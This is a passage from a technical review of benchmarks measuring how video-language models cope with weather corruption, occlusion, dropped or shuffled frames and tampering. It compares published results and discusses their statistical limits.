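| Fog | Driving | 72.3 | 63.6 | −8.7 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −7.2 |
| Night | Driving | 72.1 | 65.7 | −6.4 | −7.5 | −6.1 | −5.7 |

Glass occlusion harmed every model the most. It imitates a view through obscured glass with translucent patches, local blur and a tint. Defocus was the second most harmful corruption for 22 of the 23 models. Both can remove detail that a model cannot recover by reasoning. Overexposure mostly washes out bright areas, and the outlines of people and objects often survive.

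### Losses by model size

Qwen3.5 comes in five sizes, which makes it the best case for studying the effect of model size. The last column of the table uses the first section's correction for guessing. It shows how much of a model's advantage over random guessing (25% accuracy) remains on the corrupted clips, as a share of its original advantage.

| Qwen3.5 size (parameters) | Clean | Corrupted | Change | Share of advantage kept |
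|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 66.4 | 56.0 | −10.4 | 0.75 |
| 2 billion | 75.1 | 63.8 | −11.3 | 0.77 |
| 4 billion | 80.9 | 70.7 | −10.2 | 0.82 |
| 9 billion | 84.0 | 74.6 | −9.4 | 0.84 |
| 27 billion | 88.2 | 80.3 | −7.9 | 0.88 |

He et al. point out that the loss in points doesn't shrink steadily as models get larger, since the 2-billion-parameter model loses more than the 0.8-billion one. But the smallest model also has the fewest points to lose. After the correction, each model keeps a larger share of its advantage than the next smaller one.

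In relative terms, corruption increases the larger model's error rate more. The 0.8-billion-parameter model's error rate rises from 33.6% to 44.0%, or by about a third, while the 27-billion-parameter model's rises from 11.8% to 19.7%, or by two thirds. Someone who relies on the larger model would therefore notice a bigger change in how often it fails, although it still makes fewer than half as many errors as the smaller one.

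### Why the easiest questions lose most

L1 questions lost the most points under every corruption except motion blur, where L2 questions lost 0.1 points more. L3 questions lost the least under all twelve corruptions. Accuracy on hard questions has less room to fall, as the first section mentioned, so He et al. don't conclude that corruption harms basic perception more than complex reasoning.

In the published scores for the driving clips, rain removes almost the same share of the models' advantage over guessing at L1 and L3. Averaged over the 23 models, accuracy on the clean versions of the rain clips is 85.5% at L1 and 62.5% at L3, which is 60.5 and 37.5 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Rain lowers accuracy by 12.2 points at L1 and 7.0 points at L3, or 20% and 19% of that advantage.

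| Corruption | Share of advantage lost at L1 | Share of advantage lost at L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20% | 19% |
| Fog | 19% | 19% |
| Snow | 24% | 18% |
| Night | 13% | 15% |

After the correction, snow still harms L1 more, while night harms L3 slightly more. The large gap in points between the levels therefore comes mostly from the models' starting scores, at least on the driving clips.

Glass occlusion may be an exception. It lowers accuracy at L1 by 27.1 points, which is at least 36% of the advantage over guessing because clean accuracy can't exceed 100%. The 14.0-point loss at L3 would match that share only if clean accuracy at L3 were about 64% or lower. This is possible, but since clean accuracy averages 80.8% over the three levels, it would require an unusually steep drop from the first two levels to the third. A patch that hides the one prominent object in a clip might really reduce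 accuracy more on the simple question about that object.

The losses at L1 matter in practice whatever their cause. The team had Claude Opus 5.5 rate each question about the natural driving footage from 0 to 100 for its relevance to safety, and the average was 73.0 for L1 and 51.5 for L3. GPT-6 Sol gave higher ratings overall, but they also fell from L1 to L3. It is easier to tell whether the car stopped for a red light than to count the vehicles in a queue, and the red light matters more to a driver.

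### Limits of the paired results

Each corruption has only one strength, so the results can't show whether accuracy declines gradually as a lens gets dirtier or holds steady and then collapses. The order in the table also depends on the chosen settings, since stronger overexposure might lower accuracy more than this particular glass effect. A planned code release will let others vary the strength.

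The team also applied each corruption to a different set of source clips. It spread each daily-life corruption evenly over the source datasets. Clean accuracy on the eight resulting subsets lies between 80.6% and 82.1%, so a difference in clips is unlikely to explain why glass occlusion lowers accuracy over three times as much as overexposure. But comparing a driving corruption with a daily-life one means little, because the clips and questions come from different datasets and clean accuracy differs by about ten points.

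Small gaps within the driving set are also unreliable. Each weather condition has 2,250 questions. If rain turned 15% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right, the net loss of 9 points would have a standard error of nearly one point, and the difference between two such losses would have one of about 1.3 points. Averaging over 23 models makes the results somewhat more stable, but all the models answered the same questions, so it does not remove the chance variation in which clips went into each set. Snow, rain and fog differ by at most 0.8 points, which is too little to rank them.

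GRAPE-Bench includes no proprietary models in its paired test. It reports results for GPT, Claude and Grok only on natural footage, where it can't measure how much the weather reduced their performance.

### Driving footage in real bad weather

The natural part of GRAPE-Bench has 572 driving clips: 190 in rain, 109 in snow, 153 at night, 100 in fog or haze, and 20 in other conditions. People wrote some of the 1,716 questions and revised AI drafts for the rest, checking each answer against the footage.

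OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy, at 87.8%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 86.4%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 85.4%, which was 2.4 points (about 41 questions) below GPT-5.6 Sol but above the other four proprietary models. The proprietary models and Kimi K3 received still images, shrunk to at most 768 pixels on the longer side and compressed as JPEGs. Most of the other open-weight models received the video itself, so comparisons between the two groups involve different inputs as well as different models.

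A model can also score higher overall than another but lower on the simple questions. Kimi K3 scored 2.2 points higher than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next overall but 2.8 points lower at L1, with 86.7% correct against 89.5%.

These figures measure accuracy on degraded clips, not how much accuracy is lost to the degradation. Calculating the loss would also require the model's accuracy on clean versions of the same clips, which is unknown for natural footage. A model that scores 80% in the rain might have scored 82% on the same street on a dry day, in which case the rain hardly matters, or 95%, in which case the rain causes most of the errors.

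The fog results show that comparing conditions without clean versions of the clips can be misleading. Every model scored higher in real fog than in real rain, snow or darkness. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, got 84.0% in fog and 73.7% in rain, although it scored about 70% in both on the synthetic clips. Since fog surely doesn't improve visibility, the scores may be higher because the foggy clips show emptier roads, the haze is light, or the annotators asked easier questions about them.

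The same problem affects the most striking result, a reversal in the ranking of models. In all four synthetic driving conditions, Google's Gemma 4-31B was 3.4 to 7.0 points more accurate than Cosmos-Reason2-32B, an NVIDIA model for reasoning about physical scenes. On real footage in the same four conditions, Gemma was 5.2 to 7.4 points less accurate. He et al. found similar reversals between other pairs of models and attribute them to a broad difference between the synthetic and real sets, which differ in scenes and questions as well as weather.

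The paired scores suggest that weather explains only part of Gemma's lead on the synthetic clips. Gemma was already about 2 to 4 points ahead on the clean versions, and corruption widened the gap. Cosmos might likewise be ahead on the real roads in clear weather, perhaps because it handles ordinary driving better than clips of accidents. If so, the reversal is weak evidence of how realistic the artificial rain is. Either way, a buyer who chose between these two models by their synthetic driving scores would have picked the weaker one for the real footage.

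Filming the same roads in good and bad weather and asking the same kinds of questions about both would partly solve this problem. Boreas, one of the sources of the natural clips, already covers several seasons. The comparison would be less exact than with a synthetic pair because the traffic would still differ between recordings. But it could separate the effects of the weather from those of the road.

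### PVRBench

He, Boo and Yoon (2026), in *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?*, tested proprietary models on clean and damaged versions of videos. Their benchmark, PVRBench, uses footage from the viewpoint of a drone or a person moving through a space. It draws on UrbanVideo-Bench (1,547 drone clips from real and simulated cities) and VSI-Bench (288 videos of indoor rooms). PVRBench has over 9,000 videos, presumably because it counts several versions of each of the 1,835 source clips. Its 51,000 questions cover 27 task types, including planning a route to a landmark, estimating an object's size and recalling the order in which things appeared.

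The twelve perturbations belong to four groups:

- lighting: dusk, night, overexposure and shadow
- camera motion: sideways movement, zoom and rotation
- occlusion: static and dynamic
- weather: fog, rain and snow

Software creates a mask for every frame. One part marks which pixels to change, and the other sets how strongly to change each one. The published formula multiplies the frame by this mask. This must be a simplification, because multiplying by numbers between 0 and 1 can only darken a picture, while fog and overexposure brighten it. The software also fits the masks to the scene, for instance by using estimated depth to place an obstacle in the foreground.

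The masks change smoothly over time, so fog or a passing obstacle looks continuous from frame to frame. He, Boo and Yoon apply the same masks to a given video for every model they test. Their training method, ROVA, also shuffles the frames, but shuffling isn't among the benchmark's twelve perturbations, so the test clips presumably keep their order.

Each response gets an accuracy score, and GPT-4o rates the model's written reasoning from 0 to 5 on fragility, consistency, belief, recovery and attention. The reported average leaves out fragility, for which lower is better. The table shows results for models without ROVA training. Relative loss is the loss divided by clean accuracy.

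| Model | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Loss in points | Relative loss | Reasoning score, clean to perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 55% | 7 | 11% | 3.91 to 3.52 |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 51% | 8 | 14% | 3.82 to 3.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 44% | 9 | 17% | 3.65 to 3.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57% | 45% | 12 | 21% | 3.64 to 3.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51% | 33% | 18 | 35% | 3.41 to 2.55 |
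| InternVL2.5-8B | 46% | 31% | 15 | 33% | 3.15 to 2.32 |
| VideoChat2-7B | 34% | 25% | 9 | 26% | 2.88 to 2.08 |

The paper's headline drop of up to 35% is relative. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model with that drop, lost 18 percentage points, which is the figure to compare with the 7.8 to 11.4 points in GRAPE-Bench. The 18-point loss is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives the model's original accuracy as 43% instead of 51%. If both accuracies refer to the same test, the loss would be 10 points.

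VideoChat2 is an example of the problem with weak models described in the first section. It lost as many points as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its score on clean video was only 34%.

Occlusion harmed every model most. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 28% under occlusion and 34% or 35% under the other three groups of corruptions. Together with the GRAPE-Bench result for glass, this suggests that covering part of the view does more harm than changing the light. The agreement is limited evidence, though, because each team chose how strong to make its effects.

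The reasoning scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4o is both the judge and one of the models tested, so it rates its own reasoning. The ratings also depend on whether the reasoning shows awareness of the perturbation, which has no obvious meaning for a clean clip, so the clean and perturbed ratings may not measure quite the same thing. He, Boo and Yoon wanted to find out whether failures come from poor perception or fragile reasoning, but a lower rating could reflect either, because a model that mistakes a bus for a building will also reason badly about where to turn. One could separate the two by giving the model a correct written description of the damaged scene and checking whether its reasoning recovers.

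### A broader benchmark that includes visual noise

An earlier benchmark, presented in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tests 23 models on 30 tasks that range from safety and privacy to robustness. One task measures accuracy on MVBench questions about videos with added noise. Another reorders or removes frames.

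Wang and colleagues report that proprietary models do better on clean data but are vulnerable to noise. Their main ranking doesn't isolate this effect because it combines the noise task with a test of captioning unusual videos, which uses aerial footage. On that combined measure, LLaVA-Video-72B came first and Claude 4 Sonnet, which ranked first overall, came 21st. Its low rank could reflect trouble with noise or a different captioning style, and a rank doesn't show how many points a model lost.

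### What whole-clip damage can say about redundancy

A large loss under whole-clip corruption is good evidence that models use the video. Glass occlusion lowered average accuracy by 20.1 points, so the corruption affected the result on at least a fifth of the questions. Allowing for lucky guesses raises that share to about 27%. Some of the loss could come from strange-looking frames distracting a model from an answer it could have picked from the wording alone, but even then the video affected the answer.

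The size of the loss doesn't establish whether temporal redundancy works. Defocus, for example, can cause a loss even if redundancy works, because it blurs every copy of the evidence at once. The loss from overexposure is only 5.7 points, but this may be because each frame is still readable by itself.

Moving damage is a partial exception, because rain and passing obstacles hide different things in different frames, so one frame may show what another hides. Existing results don't isolate this benefit. GRAPE-Bench puts moving rain and fixed droplets on different clips, and the main results of PVRBench combine static and dynamic occlusion into one score. A direct test would cover the same share of the same clip twice, once with moving obstacles and once with still ones, and compare the drops in accuracy.

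When He, Boo and Yoon gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 64 frames instead of 16, its accuracy rose under every group of perturbations. Redundancy could explain this, since more frames give the model more chances to see past a moving obstacle. But more frames can also help on a clean clip by catching events that sparse sampling misses. Crediting redundancy would require the gap between accuracy on clean and damaged clips to shrink as frames are added. Even then, it would be unclear how much an intact frame helps, because every frame in the damaged clips has some damage. Measuring that requires clips in which some frames stay clean.

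## Clips with frames missing, replaced or partly covered

Corrupting only some frames tests temporal redundancy more directly than corrupting the whole clip. When half the frames are black and the rest are clean, the clean frames often still contain the evidence, and the result depends on whether the model finds and uses it.

The first section gave 1 − p<sup>k</sup> as the chance that at least one of k copies survives. If a model answers correctly a fraction u of the time when it has the evidence, its accuracy on video-dependent questions should be about u × (1 − p<sup>k</sup>), ignoring lucky guesses. If accuracy falls faster than that, the damaged frames are probably also distracting the model from the clean ones.

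### Random and targeted loss

The three-second event in the five-minute clip appears in six of the 600 frames that a model receives at two frames a second. Removing those six frames, 1% of the total, eliminates all evidence of the event, while removing six frames at random almost never does. The chance of losing all six reaches 50% only when about 89% of the frames are removed at random.

| Share of frames lost at random | Chance that at least one of the six survives |
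|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 47% |

A model that relies on redundancy should therefore show a long flat stretch followed by a steep fall as random loss increases.

This applies only to scattered loss, since one long gap does more harm (see the first section). A 30-second outage would remove this whole event about 10% of the time, while losing the same share of frames independently would remove all six frames only one time in a million.

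Random loss mainly measures how much spare evidence the sampled frames contain. Targeted loss measures whether the answer depends on a particular moment.

### Removing the decisive moment

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a targeted test using 1,000 videos, each with one question about a brief event, such as a ball changing direction or an item flashing on a screen. The questions cover four tasks: whether an event occurred or what it was (135 questions), how many times something happened (472), how an action unfolded (308) and what followed from it (85). Annotators rejected or revised questions that a viewer could answer without seeing the key moment.

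Guessing helps much less on this benchmark than on most multiple-choice tests. Models must write answers to 764 of the questions, and another language model compares these with a reference answer. The other 236 questions are multiple-choice, and a model must choose the right option each time the options are shuffled. With four options and four orders, independent guesses would all be correct about once in 256 attempts. People answered 84% of a sample correctly, while the best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, reached 39.6% on the full set.

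For 300 of the questions, annotators marked the start and end of every event needed for the answer, 609 events in all. The median event lasted 0.54 seconds, and half of the questions required at least two events. Liu and colleagues removed the frames showing these events and tested three models again. In a separate test on all 1,000 questions, they shuffled the frames without removing any. The table gives accuracy in per cent and changes in percentage points.

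| Model | Intact, 300 questions | Event removed | Change | Ordered, 1,000 questions | Shuffled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.67 | 15.67 | −15.00 | 27.30 | 19.40 | −7.90 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 20.67 | 13.00 | −7.67 | 17.80 | 15.40 | −2.40 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 25.33 | 14.67 | −10.67 | 24.40 | 19.20 | −5.20 |

The baselines are low, so the losses are large relative to them. Removing the event reduced Qwen's correct answers by about half, Gemma's by 42% and InternVL's by 37%. Shuffling reduced them by 29%, 21% and 13%, respectively. InternVL's loss under shuffling is a net 24 answers out of 1,000, which could be close to chance variation if many answers changed in both directions.

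The two interventions differ most on questions about whether an event occurred. The next table gives the change in points for each task.

| Model and intervention | Occurrence | Counting | Description | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, event removed | −12.50 | −15.49 | −14.13 | −19.23 |
| Qwen, shuffled | +0.74 | −10.38 | −8.44 | −5.88 |
| InternVL, event removed | −10.00 | −6.34 | −7.61 | −11.54 |
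| InternVL, shuffled | +0.74 | −3.38 | −1.62 | −4.71 |
| Gemma, event removed | −15.00 | −7.04 | −14.13 | −11.54 |
| Gemma, shuffled | +1.48 | −9.11 | −2.60 | −3.53 |

A model can notice a brief flash in a shuffled clip, but not if the frames showing it are removed. Counting repetitions is harder in a shuffled clip because the model must work out which frames belong to the same repetition. Gemma lost more on counting from shuffling than from removal, although the two figures come from different question sets. The counting losses from shuffling are evidence that these models do not treat a clip purely as an unordered collection of frames.

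Some of the figures are based on very few questions. The 300-question set has only 40 questions about occurrence and 26 about reasoning, so Qwen's 19-point loss on reasoning is a net change of five answers. The overall losses are more reliable because they involve more answers. Qwen went from 92 correct answers to 47, Gemma from 76 to 44, and InternVL from 62 to 39.

Comparing the two interventions directly would require results for shuffling on the same 300 questions, because the baselines on the two sets of questions differ by up to about three points. The removal test also lacks a control that cuts the same number of frames from elsewhere in the clip, so part of the loss could come from the cut itself. That part is probably small, because most events take up no more than a tenth of their video, although several together can take up more.

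The models still answered 13% to 16% of the questions correctly without seeing the event. Some of these answers may be guesses at a small number, and the frames just outside an annotated interval may show traces of the event. Six models that Liu and colleagues tested without video answered between 1% and 11% of the open-ended questions correctly, so the wording of a question is sometimes enough to answer it.

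### Thinning the clip evenly

Liu and colleagues also compared sampling rates of eight frames a second and one frame a second, using short videos that stayed within the frame limit at both rates. The lower rate discards seven of every eight frames at regular intervals, so the comparison gives a rough idea of the effect of untargeted frame loss.

| Model | Change from 8 frames a second to 1, in points |
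|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −14.72 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | −7.50 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −6.00 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.50 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | +2.50 |

Removing seven-eighths of the frames lowered Qwen3.6's and Gemma's scores by about half as many points as removing the frames that showed the event. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, but the ordering is what we would expect if many frames are redundant. InternVL did slightly better with fewer frames, perhaps because its answers made little use of the extra ones.

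Random loss would probably do somewhat more harm than this even thinning. At one frame a second, a two-second event always appears in two frames. If each of its 16 frames at the higher rate instead had a seven-in-eight chance of being lost, the clip would miss the event entirely about 12% of the time. A half-second event would appear about 50% of the time after even thinning and 41% after random loss.

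### Evidence that the models received but did not use

The redundancy formula assumes that one clean copy is enough, but Moment-Video shows that this can be far from true. Two annotators inspected the frames that reached each model and judged whether a person could answer from them. The frames adequately showed 42% to 44% of the necessary events at one frame a second and 90% to 97% at eight. At the higher rate, they contained enough evidence for 278 to 291 of the 300 questions, depending on the open-weight model, yet the models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly.

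Like questions that don't depend on the video, accuracy this low hides the effect of random frame loss, because the model already gets most questions wrong before any frames are lost.

Part of the difficulty seems to be finding the right moment. When Liu and colleagues asked three models for the start and end times of the events behind an answer, the models located every necessary event for at most 10% of the questions. Accuracy on those questions was 12.8 to 15.6 points higher than on the others. This suggests that an intact frame often fails to help because the model doesn't pick it out. Better searching might not raise accuracy by that much, though, because events that are easy to find may also be easy to describe.

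### Combining partly covered frames

When frames are redundant, a model needs to find only one good one. A fence or a slowly moving obstacle can create a harder problem, in which no single frame shows enough and the model must combine several. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 379 questions about 358 videos from NExT-QA.

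The test is one of five in their benchmark, REVEAL. The others cover false claims by the user, answers suggested by the prompt, expected event order and camera motion. Sethuraman and colleagues call the test "spatiotemporal occlusion" in the February 2026 version and "cross-frame integration" in a later version for a workshop at ICML 2026. The five tests are otherwise the same.

The team repeated each frame four times and covered 75% of each copy with black vertical strips, leaving a different quarter of the picture visible in each. This raises the rate from 24 to 96 frames a second, fast enough for people to merge the quarters into a whole picture. The table gives the February results, in per cent, for the 196 questions about time. "Kept" is the share of answers correct on the intact clip that stayed correct on the covered one.

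| | Intact, must choose | Covered, must choose | Kept | Intact, may abstain | Covered, may abstain | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | – | – | 95 | 92 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 40 | 51 | 74 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51 | 31 | 61 | 57 | 19 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44 | 6 | 9 | 45 | 6 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53 | 6 | 9 | 54 | 6 | 8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 43 | 2 | 4 | 43 | 3 | 1 |

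The pattern was similar on the 183 questions about space. When abstaining was allowed, people's scores fell from 94% to 86% and Gemini's fell from 82% to 16%.

Gemini's score fell to 8% partly because it chose "cannot determine" on questions it could often have answered correctly. Without that option, it scored 40% on the same covered clips. The open-weight models scored only 2% to 6% when they had to choose, although guessing among NExT-QA's five options should yield about 20%. Missing evidence alone can't explain scores so far below chance. The models may have given unusable replies, or the black strips may have pushed them towards particular wrong options.

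Frame sampling is a further problem, because people watched the full sequence but the models may never have received the full picture. Gemini received 24 of the 96 frames per second. If these were exactly every fourth frame, it always got the same quarter of the picture. The open-weight models received 64 frames for the entire clip, so they would rarely have received the four pieces of one moment together.

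The later version adds a test that largely avoids this problem. It cuts one image into four quadrants and presents them either one after another as a video or together in a two-by-two grid. The images contain several objects in different corners or a word that runs across the centre, so one quadrant isn't enough. The scores are out of 100.

| | One after another | Together in a grid |
|---|---|---|
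| Humans | 84 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 6 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 48 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 2 | 49 |

People lost 12 points when the pieces arrived in sequence instead of in a grid, and the models lost 36 to 48. The grid and the video contain the same pieces, so missing information doesn't explain the drops. This is much stronger evidence that these models have trouble combining frames than the covered videos provided.

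Sethuraman and colleagues trace the failure in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to its vision encoder, which doesn't match features between groups of frames. They also drew a thin line across two frames and asked the model which region it led to. The model succeeded when both ends of the line lay in one processing window, but failed at every line width when they lay in different frame groups. The encoder is probably not the only cause, because the language model can compare tokens from different frames afterwards.

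The models may still benefit from redundancy between frames. A model that can't combine four fragments could answer correctly from one intact frame among many black ones. The models are therefore likely to cope better with a few lost frames than with an obstacle that leaves only fragments visible at any moment.

### Noticing the damage

A model can also use an intact frame without noticing that anything is wrong with the others. Agarwal, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *MVTamperBench*, measure only the noticing. They took 3,487 videos from MVBench, which cover 19 tasks, and changed one second in the middle of each in five ways:

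- dropping: the second is missing
- masking: a black rectangle covers the picture
- repetition: the second plays twice
- rotation: the picture is upside down
- substitution: a second from another video replaces it

This produced 17,435 altered clips. For every clip, altered or not, the 45 models answered the same yes-or-no question about whether the video showed signs of tampering, such as blackouts or rotated, repeated or swapped frames. They did not answer the original MVBench questions, so the results by task show how often models detected the changes in different kinds of video, not how well they performed the tasks.

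The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's flags that were correct with the share of altered clips that it flagged.

| Model | Dropping | Masking | Repetition | Rotation | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.020 | 0.132 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.279 | 0.544 | 0.282 | 0.374 | 0.284 |
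| VILA1.5-3B | 0.457 | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.676 | 0.822 | 0.677 | 0.682 | 0.677 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| VILA1.5-40B | 0.879 | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.880 | 0.879 |

Several models detected masking more often than the other changes, probably because a black rectangle is visible in a single frame. A dropped second only slightly increases the jump between two sampled frames, and natural cuts produce jumps too.

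Much of the spread in scores may reflect how readily a model answers yes. Half of the clips in each comparison are altered, so a model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 0.667. Video-LLaVA-7B and two other models have this score for all five changes. A model that always answers no is also right on half of the clips, but its F1 is 0. Qwen2-VL-7B and Video-LLaVA-7B may therefore be equally poor at telling altered clips from clean ones, even though their F1 scores are far apart.

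The high scores beat any fixed answer but are hard to interpret. An F1 of 0.879 could mean that VILA1.5-40B flagged every altered clip and 28% of the clean ones, or 78% of the altered clips and no clean ones. Oddly, InternVL2.5-8B scored 0.875 for every change, from an upside-down picture to a missing second. It may have reacted to something that all the altered clips share, such as traces left by saving the video again. Saving the clean clips with the same software would test this. But a shared trace wouldn't explain everything, because other models scored higher when the altered part lasted two or three seconds.

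The wording of the question mattered a great deal. When Agarwal and colleagues asked about tampering in general, without listing examples, the F1 of a model called Aria fell from 0.721 to 0.151. To score that low, Aria must have missed at least 84% of the altered clips. Agarwal and colleagues blame false alarms, but even a model that flagged every clip would score 0.667.

Asking the original MVBench questions about the same clips would show whether detecting the damage is related to answering correctly. A model that doesn't detect a one-second gap but still answers correctly probably used evidence from elsewhere, or didn't need it. If a model reports the gap and then gives a confident wrong answer, it hasn't taken the damage into account, which a user would probably find more worrying.

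## Shuffled frames, single frames and blank screens

Shuffling the sampled frames of a clip hardly lowers the accuracy of many models. These models may ignore frame order, or they may be able to use it but few of the questions require it.

### Scores before and after shuffling

Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, tested the effect of shuffling frames on two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and on several open ones, including PLLaVA and two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision. Most models received 64 frames per clip, while PLLaVA received 16. The team shuffled the frames twice, and the scores stayed about the same on every benchmark. Gemini scored higher on shuffled EgoSchema clips and GPT-4o scored higher on shuffled NExT-QA clips, which could easily happen by chance if order made no difference.

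*What Happens When* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives exact figures for LLaVA-OneVision. The table shows accuracy on shuffled clips as a percentage of accuracy on the original clips.

| Benchmark | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LongVideoBench | 104.4 | 101.4 |
| VideoVista | 100.1 | 100.1 |
| EgoSchema | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| MVBench | 98.6 | 96.0 |
| TemporalBench | 97.3 | 96.2 |
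| MLVU | 96.6 | 95.6 |
| TempCompass | 86.4 | 85.6 |
| TVBench | 83.7 | 82.7 |

Both model sizes kept over 82% of their accuracy on each of the eight benchmarks (nine, according to the paper's text). They lost the most on TVBench and TempCompass, which were designed to test temporal understanding. TemporalBench was designed for a similar purpose, but the models lost less than 4% of their accuracy on it.

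These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are because the scores include lucky guesses. Ahn and colleagues report 45.3% for the smaller model on TVBench, so its score with shuffled frames is about 37.9%. If guessing yields 25%, the model kept 64% of its advantage over guessing. If many questions have only two or three options and guessing yields a third, it kept only 38%. On EgoSchema, where guessing yields 20%, the model still kept 99% of its advantage over guessing.

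### Sorting questions by what they need

Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort the questions of seven benchmarks into four groups. Questions that both models answer correctly without the video count as answerable from text. Of the rest, those that both models answer correctly before and after shuffling the frames count as semantic, meaning that the content of the frames is enough. A question counts as temporal if either model answers it correctly with the frames in order but fails when they are shuffled. All other questions, including those that neither model can answer, form the fourth group. The table gives the percentage of questions in each group.

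| Benchmark | Questions | From text | Semantic | Temporal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 4,996 | 34.8 | 37.6 | 8.7 | 18.8 |
| EgoSchema | 500 | 26.6 | 36.4 | 9.0 | 28.0 |
| Video-MME | 2,700 | 31.1 | 30.0 | 13.7 | 25.1 |
| Perception Test | 19,140 | 19.0 | 32.8 | 16.3 | 31.9 |
| LongVideoBench | 1,337 | 27.2 | 23.0 | 17.6 | 32.2 |
| MLVU | 2,174 | 28.6 | 29.6 | 17.6 | 24.2 |
| LVBench | 1,549 | 9.0 | 20.7 | 22.9 | 47.3 |

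If these shares are right, shuffling can't lower most total scores by much. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, answered 70% of the temporal questions in NExT-QA correctly. If shuffling made it guess among the five options on every temporal question, its total score would fall by only 4.4 points.

The temporal group probably includes some questions that don't depend on order. If both models always guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on the ordered clip and then fail after shuffling for 26% to 41% of such questions, depending on whether failing requires two wrong answers or just one. The true figure is lower because real models repeat their answers more often than random guessers do. But LVBench, which has the most leftover questions, also has the largest temporal group, as expected if guessing inflates it.

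The opposite error is also possible. A question about order goes into the fourth group if both models fail it, and into the first if both can answer it from common sense.

Sorting the questions can still help explain why one model beats another. On EgoSchema, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 65.8% and LLaVA-Video-7B 61.8%, a difference of 20 questions out of 500. Judging from the scores for each group, a net 17 of Qwen's 20-question lead came from questions answerable from text. On the 45 temporal questions, Qwen answered 17 correctly and LLaVA-Video 21. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that Qwen understands time less well, but a difference of four questions could be chance.

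### Comparisons with people and specialised models

If people also answered correctly from shuffled frames, the questions would not depend on frame order. *WeaveTime* (Zhang, Shi and Yang, 2026), a study of models that process video as it arrives, compared a model with human viewers on nine tasks. In some tests, each shuffled frame had a label giving its original time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

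| Task | Model, in order | Model, shuffled | Model, shuffled with times | People, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information synopsis | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Attribute perception | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Object recognition | 80 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Spatial reasoning | 100 | 80 | 100 | 60 |
| Counting | 80 | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Action recognition | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Action reasoning | 60 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
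| Temporal perception | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Temporal reasoning | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

With the times shown, people scored 100% on every task. Without the times, they averaged 29% and did worst on counting and on questions about actions and time. The model averaged 67% on ordered clips, 58% on shuffled clips and 64% on shuffled clips with times. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people use temporal order and the model doesn't.

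The human participants' results show that the labelled frames contained everything needed to answer the questions. But the test seems to have been very small. Every score is a multiple of 20%, which suggests five questions per task, so the model's apparent improvement on temporal perception after shuffling could come from a single answer.

People also did badly on tasks that shouldn't need order. They recognised objects in only 40% of cases on shuffled clips, half the model's score, possibly because they watched the frames as a flickering video while the model received each frame as a still picture. Showing people the shuffled frames as stills, side by side, would be fairer. There is no human score for the ordered clips, so the table can't show how much shuffling lowered people's scores.

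Frame order might also matter for recognizing facial expressions, since a smile can appear or fade. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, tested models on 495 clips covering eleven emotions and 700 clips covering seven. They report that models with a language component were largely as accurate whatever the order of the frames.

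Sparse sampling may be part of the reason. Some of the most telling expressions last only a quarter to half a second. A model that receives one frame a second gets at most one frame of such an expression, and misses it at least half the time, so shuffling the frames removes little information about how the expression unfolds. Adding frames raised accuracy at first, then lowered it.

Even at their best, these models scored below specialised video classifiers that have no language component. The clips must therefore contain information that the models miss. The gap alone doesn't show that this information is in the order of the frames, because the classifiers were also trained on labelled clips of emotions.

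### From a blank screen to the full clip

Lee breaks the visual dependency gap (VDG), the accuracy that a model gains from having the video instead of a black screen, into three parts. Two conditions come between the black screen and the original video: one randomly chosen frame repeated for the whole clip, and all the sampled frames in random order. The differences between neighbouring conditions add up to the VDG:

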